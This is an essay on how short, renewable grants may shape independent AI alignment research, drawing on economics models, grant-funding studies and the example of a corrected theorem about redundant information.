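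In later reviews of *The Field of AI Alignment*, one reader said that much of what the essay calls streetlighting is researchers correctly choosing problems they have some chance of solving. The same reviewer suspected the essay got its 328 points only because it was so provocative. Another reviewer found the account of flinching insightful but thought researchers could also do great work by following their curiosity, without forcing themselves to confront the central problem. One commenter on the essay thought persistence had done as much damage as streetlighting, because many leading research agendas from 2018 had made little progress.

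### An example with assumed numbers

Some invented figures show how strong a selection effect could be. Suppose two groups of grantees want to work for two years on six-month grants, so each person needs three renewals. Grantees who write posts have a visible result in 90% of terms, while those who do slow conceptual work have one in 30%. Results in one term don't affect the next, and nobody changes what they work on.

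If the funder renews only people with a visible result, the chance of three renewals is 73% (0.9³) for someone who writes posts and about 3% (0.3³) for someone doing slow work.

A more patient funder might also renew half of the grantees who have no result. The chance of each renewal is then 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5), or 95%, for the first group and 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.5), or 65%, for the second. The chance of getting all three renewals is 86% for the first group and 27% for the second. The last row of the table assumes a funder that renews nine in ten grantees without a result, perhaps because it trusts their earlier work.

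| Whom the funder renews | Post writers who reach the last term | Slow researchers who reach the last term |
|---|---|---|
| Only those with a visible result | 73% | 3% |
| Those with a result and half of the others | 86% | 27% |
| Those with a result and nine in ten of the others | 97% | 80% |

If the two groups started the same size, slow researchers would make up 4% of those left in the last term under the strictest rule, and 24% under the middle one. Someone who met only the remaining researchers might think the field had lost interest in slow problems, even though nobody had changed their mind about what to work on.

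The table also shows that the loss of slow researchers depends heavily on how funders respond to an uneventful term. A funder who nearly always renews grants after such a term loses a fifth of its slow researchers over two years, while one who never does loses almost all of them. Gleave's remarks about strong progress and a higher bar suggest that the LTFF was not in the bottom row, but it could have been almost anywhere above it.

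Some projects would do worse than in the example, because it gives slow researchers a 30% chance of a result in every term. A researcher whose two-year proof yields nothing presentable until the end would never get past the first renewal under the strictest rule, and would have a one in eight chance of reaching the last term under the middle rule.

A grantee who knew these odds would have an incentive to change course, because under the middle rule, giving up slow work for posts raises the chance of reaching the last term from 27% to 86%. But a smaller change may also help. Suppose that spending one month of each term on something presentable, such as a literature review or an explanation of a failed definition, raises the chance of a visible result from 30% to 80%. Each renewal then has a 90% chance, so 73% of these researchers reach the last term, with five months in every six still free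 for the slow problem.

On those numbers, renewal pressure takes a sixth of a theorist's working time, which is annoying but tolerable. The loss could be larger if the writing breaks the theorist's concentration, or if the side project attracts so much more praise than the main one that it slowly takes over. It could also be smaller, since some of the writing might help with the slow problem.

### What grantees say

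In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth reported a good experience as a grantee, earning about $90,000 that year, choosing the research agenda and spending about a day on each application. Decisions usually took around a month. This seems inconsistent with the idea that renewal makes sustained conceptual work impossible. But people who are refused grants rarely write guides to independent research, and Wentworth was publishing most of the work on the two forums where funders were most likely to see it.

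Testimony that short grants changed someone's choice of work is much rarer. The most direct example is a comment on Wentworth's essay about the field, from a researcher who had recently abandoned what they called the "paper grind" and was much happier. They said they would have done so sooner if short grants hadn't made it important to show visible progress. They still thought one good paper was worth having because it makes later applications easier. This is the incentive effect that critics describe, but the evidence is one person's recollection and concerns papers rather than posts.

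Others described the pressure without saying that it had changed their own work. One commenter defended MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, but wished that some participants could explore for a year or two without six-month grant deadlines. Another mocked the way participants hurry from the programme into an LTFF application while wondering which fashionable topic to choose. A third had tried several times to work on the hardest problems while isolated and unfunded, had burned out each time and felt that funders had failed them. Longer renewals would not have solved that person's problem, which was getting a grant in the first place.

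JJ Hepburn, who ran AI Safety Support, gives the fullest account of how grantees drop out. Hepburn knew someone who had funding for a year, applied for another year and was rejected. Hepburn wrote that to a grantee in this position, it feels like "I got fired by someone I have never met". The grantee may have worked hard for a year without speaking to a grantmaker, and then a different manager reads a written report and ends the funding. Hepburn thought funders should therefore handle renewals differently from first applications.

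After Hepburn announced that AI Safety Support would close, several people got in touch about their own experiences. Some had received funding more than once but found the process so unpleasant that they never applied again, and some of those left the field. Hepburn also didn't want to be an applicant again, and said this was a core part of the decision to close the organisation. These accounts support the claim that renewal drives some people out of the field. They don't show that it favours quick work, because Hepburn's main complaint was about late and unpredictable decisions, which could be just as stressful for a grantee with ten good posts as for one with none.

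*I'm leaving AI alignment* describes another departure. Its author spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher and had funding for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020, thanks to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The author left after later applications failed. The author calls funding the main requirement for independent research because everything else depends on it, which strongly supports the claim that grantees depend on further grants. But the author did not think anyone else should have acted differently.

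Hepburn believes that the public record understates the problem because people discuss bad experiences privately and fear the consequences of publishing them. At least one person who contacted Hepburn had a draft they didn't feel comfortable posting. Hepburn's explanation is plausible in such a small field, but the public evidence for the incentive effect consists of a handful of comments, and most accounts of people leaving include little about the kind of research they were doing.

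Researchers may also hurry for reasons unrelated to grants. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that writing papers puts off people who expect AI to match human abilities soon. Jacob Hilton, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, says someone who expects this within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing. Such researchers publish their work quickly to keep pace with the latest AI models. They might do the same with a permanent salary, and they would have little interest in a project that needed five years to produce results.

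To separate these causes, somebody could follow researchers as they moved from short grants to secure jobs and see whether they took on slower problems. They could also compare grantees who narrowly won a renewal with those who narrowly missed one. Outsiders don't have the records for this. The LTFF's public database lists the grants it made, and Bergal and colleagues note that 52 grantees in the sixteen months to April 2023 asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. Without the refused applications, nobody outside the fund can work out how often it renewed conceptual researchers compared with everyone else.

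## What economics and science funding show about grant length

Most of the evidence that short grants influence what alignment researchers work on comes from a few researchers' accounts of their own experience. Economists have studied similar pressure more carefully in other settings, including biology laboratories and a computer game about selling lemonade. Much of their work starts from Gustavo Manso's model of how to pay people to try things that will probably fail.

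### Manso's model

Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) models a worker who chooses between two methods in each of two periods. The conventional method has a known chance of success. The new method's chance is unknown and initially seems lower, but one success would raise the worker's estimate of it above the conventional method's chance. Exploitation means using the conventional method in both periods. Exploration means trying the new method first, then keeping it if it succeeds or returning to the conventional method if it fails.

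Let p be the conventional method's chance of success, q the worker's initial estimate for the new method, and r the estimate after one success, so that q < p < r. If each success is worth 1, exploitation yields 2p on average and exploration yields q + qr + (1 − q)p. Exploration is therefore better when q(1 + r − p) > p. Suppose the conventional method succeeds half the time and one success would raise the estimate for the new method to 90%. The new method is then worth trying if the worker's initial estimate is above about 36%. The worker accepts worse odds in the first period because the result shows which method to use in the second. With more periods, the worker should accept even worse odds because there is more time to use that knowledge.

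Manso then adds an employer who can see whether each period ended in success but not what the worker did. The worker can also be idle, which takes no effort and has the lowest chance of success. If the employer wants exploitation, ordinary performance pay works well, and a series of short contracts is as good as a long one.

Getting the worker to explore takes a stranger contract. The employer should pay nothing for success in the first period, because the conventional method is more likely to achieve it, and should reward success in the second period instead. A worker who fails and then succeeds should earn more than one who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is risky enough, the employer should also pay something for an early failure, since failure is then good evidence that the worker tried it. But an idle worker would probably fail too, so the employer must also promise a good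 reward for succeeding twice.

The threat of dismissal after an early failure is mainly useful for discouraging idleness, but it also discourages exploration, because someone trying a new method will probably fail. If workers are tempted to be idle, the threat can reduce what the employer must pay them to explore. If they are tempted to stick to a safe method instead, it raises that pay, and the employer may do better to promise not to dismiss them, even in cases where dismissal would later save money.

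An employer who offers only one-period contracts can't make that kind of promise. Manso proves that no series of short contracts can reproduce the best contract for exploration. If exploring takes enough extra effort, short contracts can't motivate it at all, because rewarding early success leads the worker to use the conventional method and rewarding early failure leads them to do nothing. Manso cites academic tenure as an example of the long commitment that exploration needs. The worker also needs prompt feedback, because someone who doesn't know that the new method has failed can't switch back.

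Announcing that failure is acceptable may not be enough to make people take risks. Manso describes a team at Bank of America that tested new services in 25 branches and had a target failure rate of 30%. Only 10% of its experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader said they were trying to sell themselves to the bank, which wouldn't accept them if they failed too often. Grantees might react the same way to a funder who says it practises hits-based giving but has never visibly renewed anyone's grant after a failure.

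### An example with two grant terms

Some invented numbers show how renewal can change a researcher's choice. Suppose a known method produces work worth 1 in each of two grant terms. A new method has a 0.3 chance of working. If it works, it produces 2.5 in both terms. If it doesn't, the researcher has nothing to show for the first term and uses the known method in the second. (In Manso's model, a success is worth the same whichever method produced it, but the trade-off is similar.)

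The known method yields 2 over the two terms. Exploring yields 5 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7, for an average of 2.2. A funder who cares about the total should therefore want the researcher to explore, even though exploring yields only 0.75 on average in the first term.

If the funder renews the grant only when the first term succeeds, a researcher who explores and fails gets no second term, so the average from exploring falls to 0.3 × 5, or 1.5. The known method still yields 2, so a researcher who wants to produce as much valuable work as possible will choose it.

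The funder can restore the incentive to explore by sometimes renewing after a failure. If it does so with probability x, exploring yields 1.5 + 0.7x, which is more than 2 only if x is above about 71%. In this example, everyone would still play safe even if the funder renewed half of its unsuccessful grantees.

Adding more possible terms doesn't help if the funder still requires success in the first. Over ten terms, the known method yields 10, while exploring under that rule yields 7.5. Doubling the length of the first grant helps because the researcher then has time to explore, fail, return to the known method and produce an ordinary result before the funder reviews the work.

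These calculations assume that the researcher cares about the value of the work. Someone who cared only about the stipend would collect two stipends by using the known method and, under the strict rule, an average of 1.3 by exploring. Guaranteed renewal would only make them indifferent between the two. That is why Manso's contract combines tolerance of early failure with a reward for later success. For an independent grantee, that reward might be a larger grant, a better reputation or the satisfaction of solving the problem.

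### The lemonade experiment

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested these ideas on 379 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing from more than six million combinations of location, price, and the drink's colour, sweetness and lemon content. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a reasonably profitable strategy in the business district and mentioned never having tried to sell anywhere else. The best location was the school, but it required a very different recipe and price.

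Participants could therefore make small improvements to the manager's strategy or lose money for a while looking for a better one. Ederer and Manso randomly assigned them to different pay schemes. One group received a fixed wage, and another received half of its profits throughout. A third received half of its profits from the last ten periods only, so early failures did not reduce their pay. Two more groups had the same delayed pay but would have to stop after ten periods if they had earned less than 800 francs, the experiment's currency. One of these groups would receive 250 francs ($2.50) in severance pay if stopped.

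| Pay scheme | Early choices away from the business district | Participants at the school in the last period |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Share of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Share of later profits | 82% | 80% |
| Share of later profits, with threat of dismissal | 47% | 45% |
| Share of later profits, with threat of dismissal and severance pay | 59% | 65% |

The threat of dismissal almost eliminated the benefit of delayed pay. It had a larger effect on participants who were more risk-averse in a separate test. Participants on a fixed wage explored quite a lot but less systematically: 55% of them kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those who received a share of later profits.

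The evidence for severance pay is weaker. The last column leaves out participants whom the experimenters dismissed after ten periods. When Ederer and Manso included everyone and looked at locations after those ten periods, the threat of dismissal was still clearly harmful, but the benefit of severance pay could have been due to chance.

Ederer and Manso also point out that how much harm the threat does depends on where they set the threshold. Participants could earn 800 francs without leaving the business district, so playing safe protected them. If the school had been the only location profitable enough to meet the threshold, the same threat might have pushed people to explore. Grant renewal resembles the actual experiment if a competent forum post or small experiment satisfies the funder. If the funder insisted on progress on the hardest problems, safe work would offer much less protection,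 but many good researchers might fail the test.

The stakes were small, sessions lasted about an hour, and participants learned their profits after every period. None of the schemes combined a fixed wage with the threat of dismissal, which would most closely match a renewable stipend. The experiment is still the clearest evidence that the threat changes what people try, because participants were randomly assigned to face it.

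### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grants

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso looked for the same effect among working scientists in *Incentives and Creativity* (2009, final version 2011). They compared two funders of biomedical research in the United States. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, typically funds a scientist's specified project for three to five years and is unforgiving at renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private organisation, appoints scientists for about five years and lets them change direction. Its reviewers give detailed feedback, and scientists who lose their appointments receive two more years of support while they look for other funding.

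In practice, HHMI was also lenient at the first review, ending 15.5% of appointments then and 28.3% at the second. A scientist's publications during the term had no detectable effect on the first decision but a clear effect on the second. This is quite close to the optimal policy in Manso's model, which combines early tolerance with later rewards for results.

Azoulay and colleagues tell the story of Mario Capecchi, who proposed three projects to the NIH in 1980. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He worked almost entirely on the third anyway. It succeeded within four years, the NIH renewed the grant, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the research. Capecchi believed his funding would have ended abruptly if the project had failed. A scientist who took the same risk and failed would probably be much less well known.

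Azoulay and colleagues compared how output changed for 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and for 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but depended mainly on the NIH. Because HHMI had picked people with stronger records, the researchers gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled its appointees.

In their preferred estimates, appointment by HHMI increased a scientist's publications by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% of papers in the field by 97%. The HHMI scientists' papers also covered newer topics and overlapped less with their own earlier work. But they published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. HHMI might have been good at choosing people who were about to succeed, which would explain the additional highly cited papers but wouldn't obviously explain the additional unsuccessful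 ones.

The benefits took four or five years to appear. For the first three years after appointment, the HHMI scientists and the prize winners published at similar rates, and the prize winners may have been slightly ahead in highly cited papers. A funder who checked after two years would have found no sign that the more generous arrangement was working.

The study can't show how much of this was due to longer funding. HHMI scientists also had more money, more freedom, better feedback and more support if they lost their appointments. They didn't publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. HHMI also didn't choose its scientists at random. Universities nominated them, and a panel of experts may have spotted people about to take their work in a new direction. Azoulay and colleagues argue that the incentives explain most of the difference, and the flops give some support to this.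 But the study compares two whole systems among elite scientists, so its 97% shouldn't be used as an estimate of the effect of longer grants.

### What US professors say they would do

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, separated length from the other features of a grant by asking researchers about hypothetical grants. They emailed about 132,000 professors at roughly 150 large American research institutions. Only 3.3% completed the survey, although their publications and grant funding were similar to those of nonrespondents. The analysis covers 4,175 professors in fields ranging from engineering to history.

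Each professor imagined receiving a grant of $100,000 to $2 million lasting two to ten years, with both figures chosen at random. They then picked from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would allow them to make. Overall, 53% said they would pursue riskier projects, 36% that they would work faster and 33% that they would take on projects less related to their current work.

Longer grants made professors less likely to choose speed. On average, they had no clear effect on whether professors chose riskier projects, but tenured professors became more willing to take risks as grants got longer, while those without tenure did not. Myers and Tham suggest that professors without tenure may face decisions about their jobs on a timescale where a slightly longer grant makes no difference. Tenured professors may also have strong enough reputations to take the risk.

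Making a grant 15 to 30% longer or larger, which Myers and Tham consider a realistic change, shifted the professors' choices by only 1 to 2 percentage points. They conclude that a grant's design probably has more influence on who applies than on how the winners behave.

In a second exercise, each professor compared a grant of two to five years with one of six to ten years and said how much money the longer grant would have to provide for them to value the two equally. On average, they would give up about $50,000, or roughly 7% of the money, for an extra year. They valued a 1% increase in a grant's size nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in its length.

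The professors had good reasons to care mostly about money, so their answers may be weak evidence against the complaint that grants are too short. They earned about $157,000 a year on average, of which only $25,000 depended on grants. For them, a longer grant meant more time to spend a research budget while their universities kept paying most of their salaries. An independent grantee may live on the whole grant. Spreading a $50,000 stipend over twelve months instead of six would halve the grantee's monthly income, so hardly anyone would welcome extra time without extra money. Grantees usually want a longer period of guaranteed pay, which Myers and Tham didn't ask about.

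Asking professors what they would do also has limits, because they may not know how a grant would affect them and can say they would take more risks without having to take any. On the other hand, the survey may miss the effect of a more radical change, since removing a constraint altogether could have a large effect even if loosening it slightly has almost none. In an earlier survey of scientists who had received money from Fast Grants, a quick funding scheme, 78% said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands didn't constrain them.

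### Which NIH grants get renewed

In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied funders' renewal decisions using 103,164 terms of NIH grants between 1980 and 2015, about 45% of which led to a renewal. They used the papers from each grant to measure its risk in four ways, then compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth.

| Sign that a grant was risky | Difference in renewal rate, riskiest tenth against safest tenth |
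|---|---|
| Its papers included both great successes and flops | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Its papers displaced earlier work in the field | 11.1 points lower |
| The scientist moved away from their own earlier work | 6.9 points lower |
| The work differed from what others in the field were doing | 4.0 points lower |

The penalty for risk was generally larger for scientists on their first major NIH grant and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences, though some of these estimates are imprecise. A track record therefore seems to give scientists some freedom to take risks. Scientists who changed direction also had lower renewal rates, even when they had proposed the change in their applications and the NIH had agreed to fund it.

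However, grants on newer topics did better at renewal, so the reviewers weren't simply hostile to unfamiliar ideas. Alignment funders may also treat novelty differently from risk, happily supporting an unusual research agenda but refusing to renew it after a term without clear results.

Azoulay and Greenblatt describe these figures as correlations. Their data don't include rejected applications, and some scientists whose grants ended may never have asked for more money. Reviewers might also have been right to be cautious about risky work. But among the grants that the NIH did renew, those with a riskier history generally produced papers cited by more patents, which suggests that reviewers had held them to too high a standard.

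*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises a 2022 study by Veugelers and colleagues of European Research Council grants. Early-career researchers who won a grant were more likely to do risky work than those who applied and failed, but senior researchers showed no sign of this effect. Myers and Tham found nearly the reverse, with only tenured professors becoming bolder, but the two studies examined different things. Winning a grant can transform a young scientist's prospects, while adding a year to an existing grant may not.

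### Grantees without job security

Independent alignment grantees have less security than nearly everyone in these studies. If they lose a grant, they may have no income, whereas an NIH-funded scientist would often still have a university job.

The pressure to play safe could be much stronger for researchers who would lose their income if they failed. In the two-term example, a researcher who explores and fails loses only the chance to do more work. If they also lose their income, they will want even better odds before they take the risk. The lemonade experiment is consistent with this, since the threat of dismissal most affected the most cautious people. So are the NIH figures, in which taking risks hurt newcomers most.

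*A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends* (2025) supports this reading with a more abstract model, in which a person divides their time between an ambitious project and reliable work that keeps them solvent. With a financial safety net, they explore for longer because they no longer need to reserve time for the reliable work. The model also implies that giving people money is a better way to prolong exploration than urging them to persist, since urging leaves them worse off if the project fails. Grantees who write a few safe posts before each renewal are dividing their time in much the same way.

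Interruptions in funding also cause losses, even when the money eventually arrives. In interviews reported in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), a laboratory head who depends on a single NIH grant is described as "really exposed to the vagaries of the funding cycle". Another recalled a technician who had to look for other work and had left by the time the laboratory secured its money. An independent theorist has no staff to lose but, like the technician, may have to take another job while waiting for a decision, and the project then stops completely.

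Yet insecurity might also make a modestly longer grant useless. Professors without tenure didn't become more willing to take risks when Myers and Tham offered them more time, and independent grantees are even less secure. A grantee who expects to look for a job within two years needs work that will impress an employer, whether the current grant lasts six months or twelve. The HHMI scientists also took at least four years to pull ahead, which is as long as eight consecutive six-month grants.

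The comparison with untenured professors is inexact because extending a professor's grant doesn't postpone the tenure review, which is the decision that matters most. For many independent grantees, that decision is the grant renewal, which a longer grant does postpone. Caution about longer grants that rests on this comparison is therefore less persuasive for people who want to stay independent than for those who plan to find a job soon.

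A realistic change for professors was 15 to 30%, but moving from six months to a year doubles a grant's length, and moving to two years quadruples it. On Myers and Tham's estimates, doubling the length would reduce the share of professors who choose to work faster by about 4 percentage points, and quadrupling it by about 8. These effects are still fairly small, and the survey didn't cover grants shorter than two years, so nobody knows whether the same pattern holds for them.

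Time is probably more valuable relative to money for researchers who don't need a laboratory. Myers and Tham expected researchers with expensive equipment and staff to care most about the size of a grant, and their results were consistent with that. A theorist needs little money beyond living costs and can abandon a failed approach quickly, with no team to retrain or equipment to sell. Some of the benefits of HHMI funding may have come from paying for large laboratories, and those wouldn't carry over to theoretical work.

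Manso's model also fits slow conceptual work imperfectly. In the model, one period is enough to learn something useful about the new method, but a theorist may finish a six-month term with neither a success nor an informative failure. Tolerating one such term would not be enough, and the funder would find it hard to tell the theorist from someone who had done nothing. The risk of idleness in the model is therefore relevant, even though most people who accept insecure pay to work on alignment are probably well motivated. They may be more tempted by safe projects than by idleness, in which case the threat of losing the grant does more harm than good.

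A longer grant could help determined researchers stay funded, even if it changed nobody's choice of project. Suppose a question takes eighteen months to produce a presentable result, and the funder renews half of the grantees who have nothing to show. Someone on six-month grants must pass two reviews before the result arrives, and has a 25% chance of passing both. Someone on one-year grants faces only one review, so the chance is 50%. An eighteen-month grant funds the researcher until the result is ready.

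Those odds might not persuade a cautious person to start, but they would make a considerable difference to someone who was going to work on the question anyway. The one-year grant's advantage also depends on the funder being as willing to renew after a year without results as after six months without them. If it renewed only a quarter of grantees who had nothing to show after a year, the researcher would have the same 25% chance as before.

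## Whether regular writing improves vague thinking

Defenders of short grants argue that writing up work every few months improves the work, regardless of what the funder learns from it. A researcher who has to explain an idea finds out which parts are missing and must choose definitions and examples that could turn out to be wrong. Readers can then point out mistakes and earlier attempts at the same problem. In a field without agreed frames, explaining one's own may be part of the research.

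### Gaps that feel filled

Graham (2022), an essayist and programmer, argues in *Putting Ideas into Words* that ideas often feel complete until someone tries to write them down. He may spend two weeks on an essay and reread the drafts 50 times, pretending to be a stranger who knows only what is on the page. Half the ideas in a finished essay may come during the writing. Graham concludes that nobody has fully formed ideas about a subject they have never written about. He makes a partial exception for formal subjects such as chess, which people can play in their heads, but even mathematicians don't seem to trust a proof above a certain length until they have written it out.

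An essayist can be expected to find essays useful, but experiments support the narrower claim that people overestimate their understanding until they have to explain something. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, and afterwards rated their understanding lower. They had been more overconfident about mechanisms than about facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have found the same illusion in experts.

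One reason may be that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. Similarly, a theorist who knows what a definition of "goal" should achieve, such as predicting which systems will resist being switched off, could feel as if they already have the definition.

People may not need to write anything to notice such gaps. *Reflecting on explanatory ability* (2016) reports nine experiments on briefly considering how well one could explain something step by step. This reduced overconfidence nearly as much as producing a full explanation did, and for complex objects it was 20 times faster. Talking may also work. *Does increasing social presence enhance the effectiveness of writing explanations?* (Jacob, Lachner and Scheiter, 2021) reviews several studies in which students learned more from explaining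 aloud than in writing. In the paper's own experiment, 137 university students read a short text on immunology. Some then explained it aloud, some in a text editor and some in a mock chat with an imaginary student, while the rest recalled it without explaining. The groups' later test results did not differ detectably.

Schoolchildren do seem to benefit from writing. *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (2020) combined 56 experiments and found that writing about the material improved learning by about 0.3 standard deviations. But these children were learning things their teachers already understood. A theorist who explains agency badly can't look up the correct answer the way someone who explains a zipper badly can. The experiments are therefore good evidence that explaining reveals gaps, but much weaker evidence that it helps anyone fill a gap no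 one has filled before.

In *Learning By Writing*, Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, describes a way of using drafts for both purposes. Karnofsky reads a few prominent pieces on each side of a question and writes down a hypothesis long before being qualified to have one. The next steps are to defend it aggressively, list its weaknesses and read whatever seems most likely to change the conclusion. Sometimes Karnofsky switches sides without being convinced, to see how well the opposite case holds up. In one investigation, Karnofsky started from the claim that life had improved steadily throughout history, then switched to the claim that hunter-gatherers got important things right that later societies still haven't recovered. Karnofsky now thinks both claims are wrong.

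Karnofsky shows a draft to outside readers only at the last step, when he can no longer easily tear it apart himself. Most of the benefit comes from private writing, so a grantee could get it without publishing anything. But people may not keep writing privately. Karnofsky finds the process exhausting and much less pleasant than reading. Graham, in *Writing, Briefly*, recommends publishing online because having an audience makes people write more.

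### A vague claim about agents

Writing can also turn an intuition into a claim that somebody can disprove. The natural abstraction hypothesis, that very different minds will use the same concepts, is very hard to refute when stated so loosely. If two minds seemed to use different concepts, a defender could reply that one wasn't capable enough, or that the concepts were the same underneath.

In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) tried to prove one small part of a mathematical version of this idea. If a photograph of a dog is cut in half and either half is enough to identify the animal, then seeing the second half adds almost no information about whether it is a dog. This redundancy matters because two agents who see different parts of the world can share a concept only if both parts contain the information it depends on.

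Call the left half A, the right half B and the label L. The label is redundant if the probabilities for L given both halves are close to the probabilities given either half alone:

P(L | A, B) ≈ P(L | A) and P(L | A, B) ≈ P(L | B)

Wentworth and Lorell used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to measure how far each condition was from holding exactly. They then replaced L with a new label, L′, drawn at random from the distribution of L given B alone, so once B is known, A gives no further information about L′. Intuitively, B should also give very little further information about L′ once A is known, because A and B contained nearly the same information about the original label. Under their theorem, if each original error was at most ε, the new error would be at most 9ε.

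The proof first shrank all the errors by using a version of the label that is usually blank. It then applied an approximation that works only when the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities is close to one. But shrinking two probabilities doesn't make their ratio close to one. If 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.002 and 0.001, the difference is tiny, but the first is still twice the second.

An early commenter, Jeremy Gillen, wrote that the shrinking step felt like magic and was therefore a little suspicious, though everything else made sense. About eight weeks after the post appeared, Gillen and Alfred Harwood presented a counterexample to *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* in which the new error was more than ten times the larger of the original two. In later examples this ratio had no upper limit, so replacing the theorem's factor of 9 with a bigger number wouldn't fix the theorem.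 Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical tests but assumed they were computing errors. After checking the new counterexample, they were more than 80% confident that it was fatal to a large part of their theory.

Two weeks later, Lorell (2025) published a repaired result in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The new measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, treats two distributions symmetrically. Lorell proved that under this measure each new error is at most five times the sum of the original errors. That sum includes the error on a third condition, that the label accounts for everything the two halves have in common.

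One reader suggested that the original measure had failed because KL divergence weights each discrepancy by how likely the case is. A case that is rare with the original label may be much more common with the new one, so it barely affects the original errors but can dominate the new error.

This exchange is good evidence that it helps to write a claim down precisely. A small computer program could show that the theorem was false, which would have been impossible with the original intuition. Wentworth and Lorell learned of a serious problem within two months and knew where to look for a repair.

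The precise version also left a lot out. It covers two variables and a label but no agents, so it could be true even if real minds turned out to have incompatible concepts. Most people who care whether AI systems will share human concepts can't follow the proof. Lorell was also unsure whether the new measure was the right one. One commenter warned against choosing a mathematical definition for convenience, since different definitions mean different things. Another thought KL divergence had been a principled choice, because it measures how much worse a mind predicts the world when it uses the wrong model. If the second commenter is right, the repaired theorem may be correct but be about a slightly different question.

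### Definitions that come too early

Economists' definition of goal-directedness is precise, but it counts a rock as having a goal. The definition does little harm because this problem is obvious. A definition that fails only in unfamiliar cases could mislead researchers for years.

Precision may even make such mistakes harder to notice. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue that scientists usually overestimate their understanding, especially when a mathematical model predicts the data well. In the 1690s, for example, Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was most likely, but his explanation was faulty and would have produced wrong answers to slightly different questions. Their essay offers historical examples rather than an experiment, but the worry applies to a theorist who has a correct proof about a badly chosen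 definition.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as tsvibt, has worked on aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) for about a decade. Benson-Tilsen thinks that minds are too large and strange to understand by discussing only what is neatly mathematical or empirical (*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, 2025). Researchers who try will look where it is easiest to look rather than where the answers are likely to be. They may also go years without questioning a basic assumption and build a career on it in the meantime.

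Benson-Tilsen still wants researchers to attack their own proposals rather than leave them vague, and to continue until they understand the fundamental reason each one can't work. One way to do this is a game called Builder/Breaker, in which the builder proposes a design for a safe AI and the breaker looks for a way it could fail. Benson-Tilsen recommends that researchers play it five or ten times as much as they otherwise would, mostly on their own proposals but also on published ones. When a proposal fails, Benson-Tilsen wants them to guess at a general rule about what every successful proposal must do, then look for arguments against the rule.

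Benson-Tilsen also warns against crushing "butterfly ideas", which are too new and fragile to survive full criticism. Protecting them is hard to reconcile with relentless doubt, and a renewal date makes it harder because ideas then have to be ready by a deadline. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth's guide for newcomers, offers a useful compromise by advising researchers to trace where an intuition came from and explain that to readers without formalising every part of it. For example, long before they have a theorem, theorists can sketch an experiment that might bear on the idea. Readers can still identify any mistakes in such a post.

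### What readers add

Wentworth and Lorell already had the evidence against their theorem, but they had explained it away. One of the two critics made the same mistake at first, and spent a full day looking for a bug before taking the counterexample seriously. Outsiders can be useful even if they are no more skilled than the author because, as a commenter on *Review AI Alignment posts* pointed out, they only need to make different mistakes.

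Readers can also point out that an idea isn't new. Wentworth's guide quotes Adam Shimi's observation that most people who try to go in a new direction end up going in the obvious one everybody has tried. A newcomer can read for months without finding out that a proposal failed years ago, perhaps under another name, while an experienced researcher may recognise it at once.

But publishing a post doesn't guarantee that such a person will read it. Vanessa Kosoy's disappointment at the response to her long mathematical post on infra-Bayesian physicalism prompted *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks* in January 2022. Her post proposed a solution to a problem that had been open for years, but it had no comments after more than five weeks, about a fifth of a six-month grant. One reader had really wanted to study it but put it off because of the dense, unfamiliar notation, then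 forgot. A search of about 200 other posts found more with at least 20 points and no response on the Alignment Forum. A separate project to provide careful peer review had already stopped because the reviewers didn't have time.

Even posts that attract comments may not get the kind their authors need. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, complained in the discussion of *Review AI Alignment posts* that forum readers rarely engage with details. Shah expected formal reviews to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing. Shah gave other researchers detailed feedback, but usually in private and on papers. Making that feedback public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because it would have to make sense to people with very different backgrounds.

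If Shah's experience is typical, the most useful reader may be a colleague who reads a private draft. Private drafts also suit researchers who keep results secret for safety reasons, as MIRI has done with some of its work. But independent grantees have no colleagues nearby, so they may have to ask strangers. According to Wentworth's guide, experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising but are much more likely to reply to a direct message.

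Some newer projects try to make careful reading less dependent on luck. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), a conference journal with nine papers in its first issue, pays its reviewers and has them write abstracts for other readers. *An Alignment Journal*, a plan for another journal, says that forums provide too little depth and filtering. The new journal will focus on conceptual and theoretical work at first, and the plan describes tools that would ask authors to address likely objections before human review.

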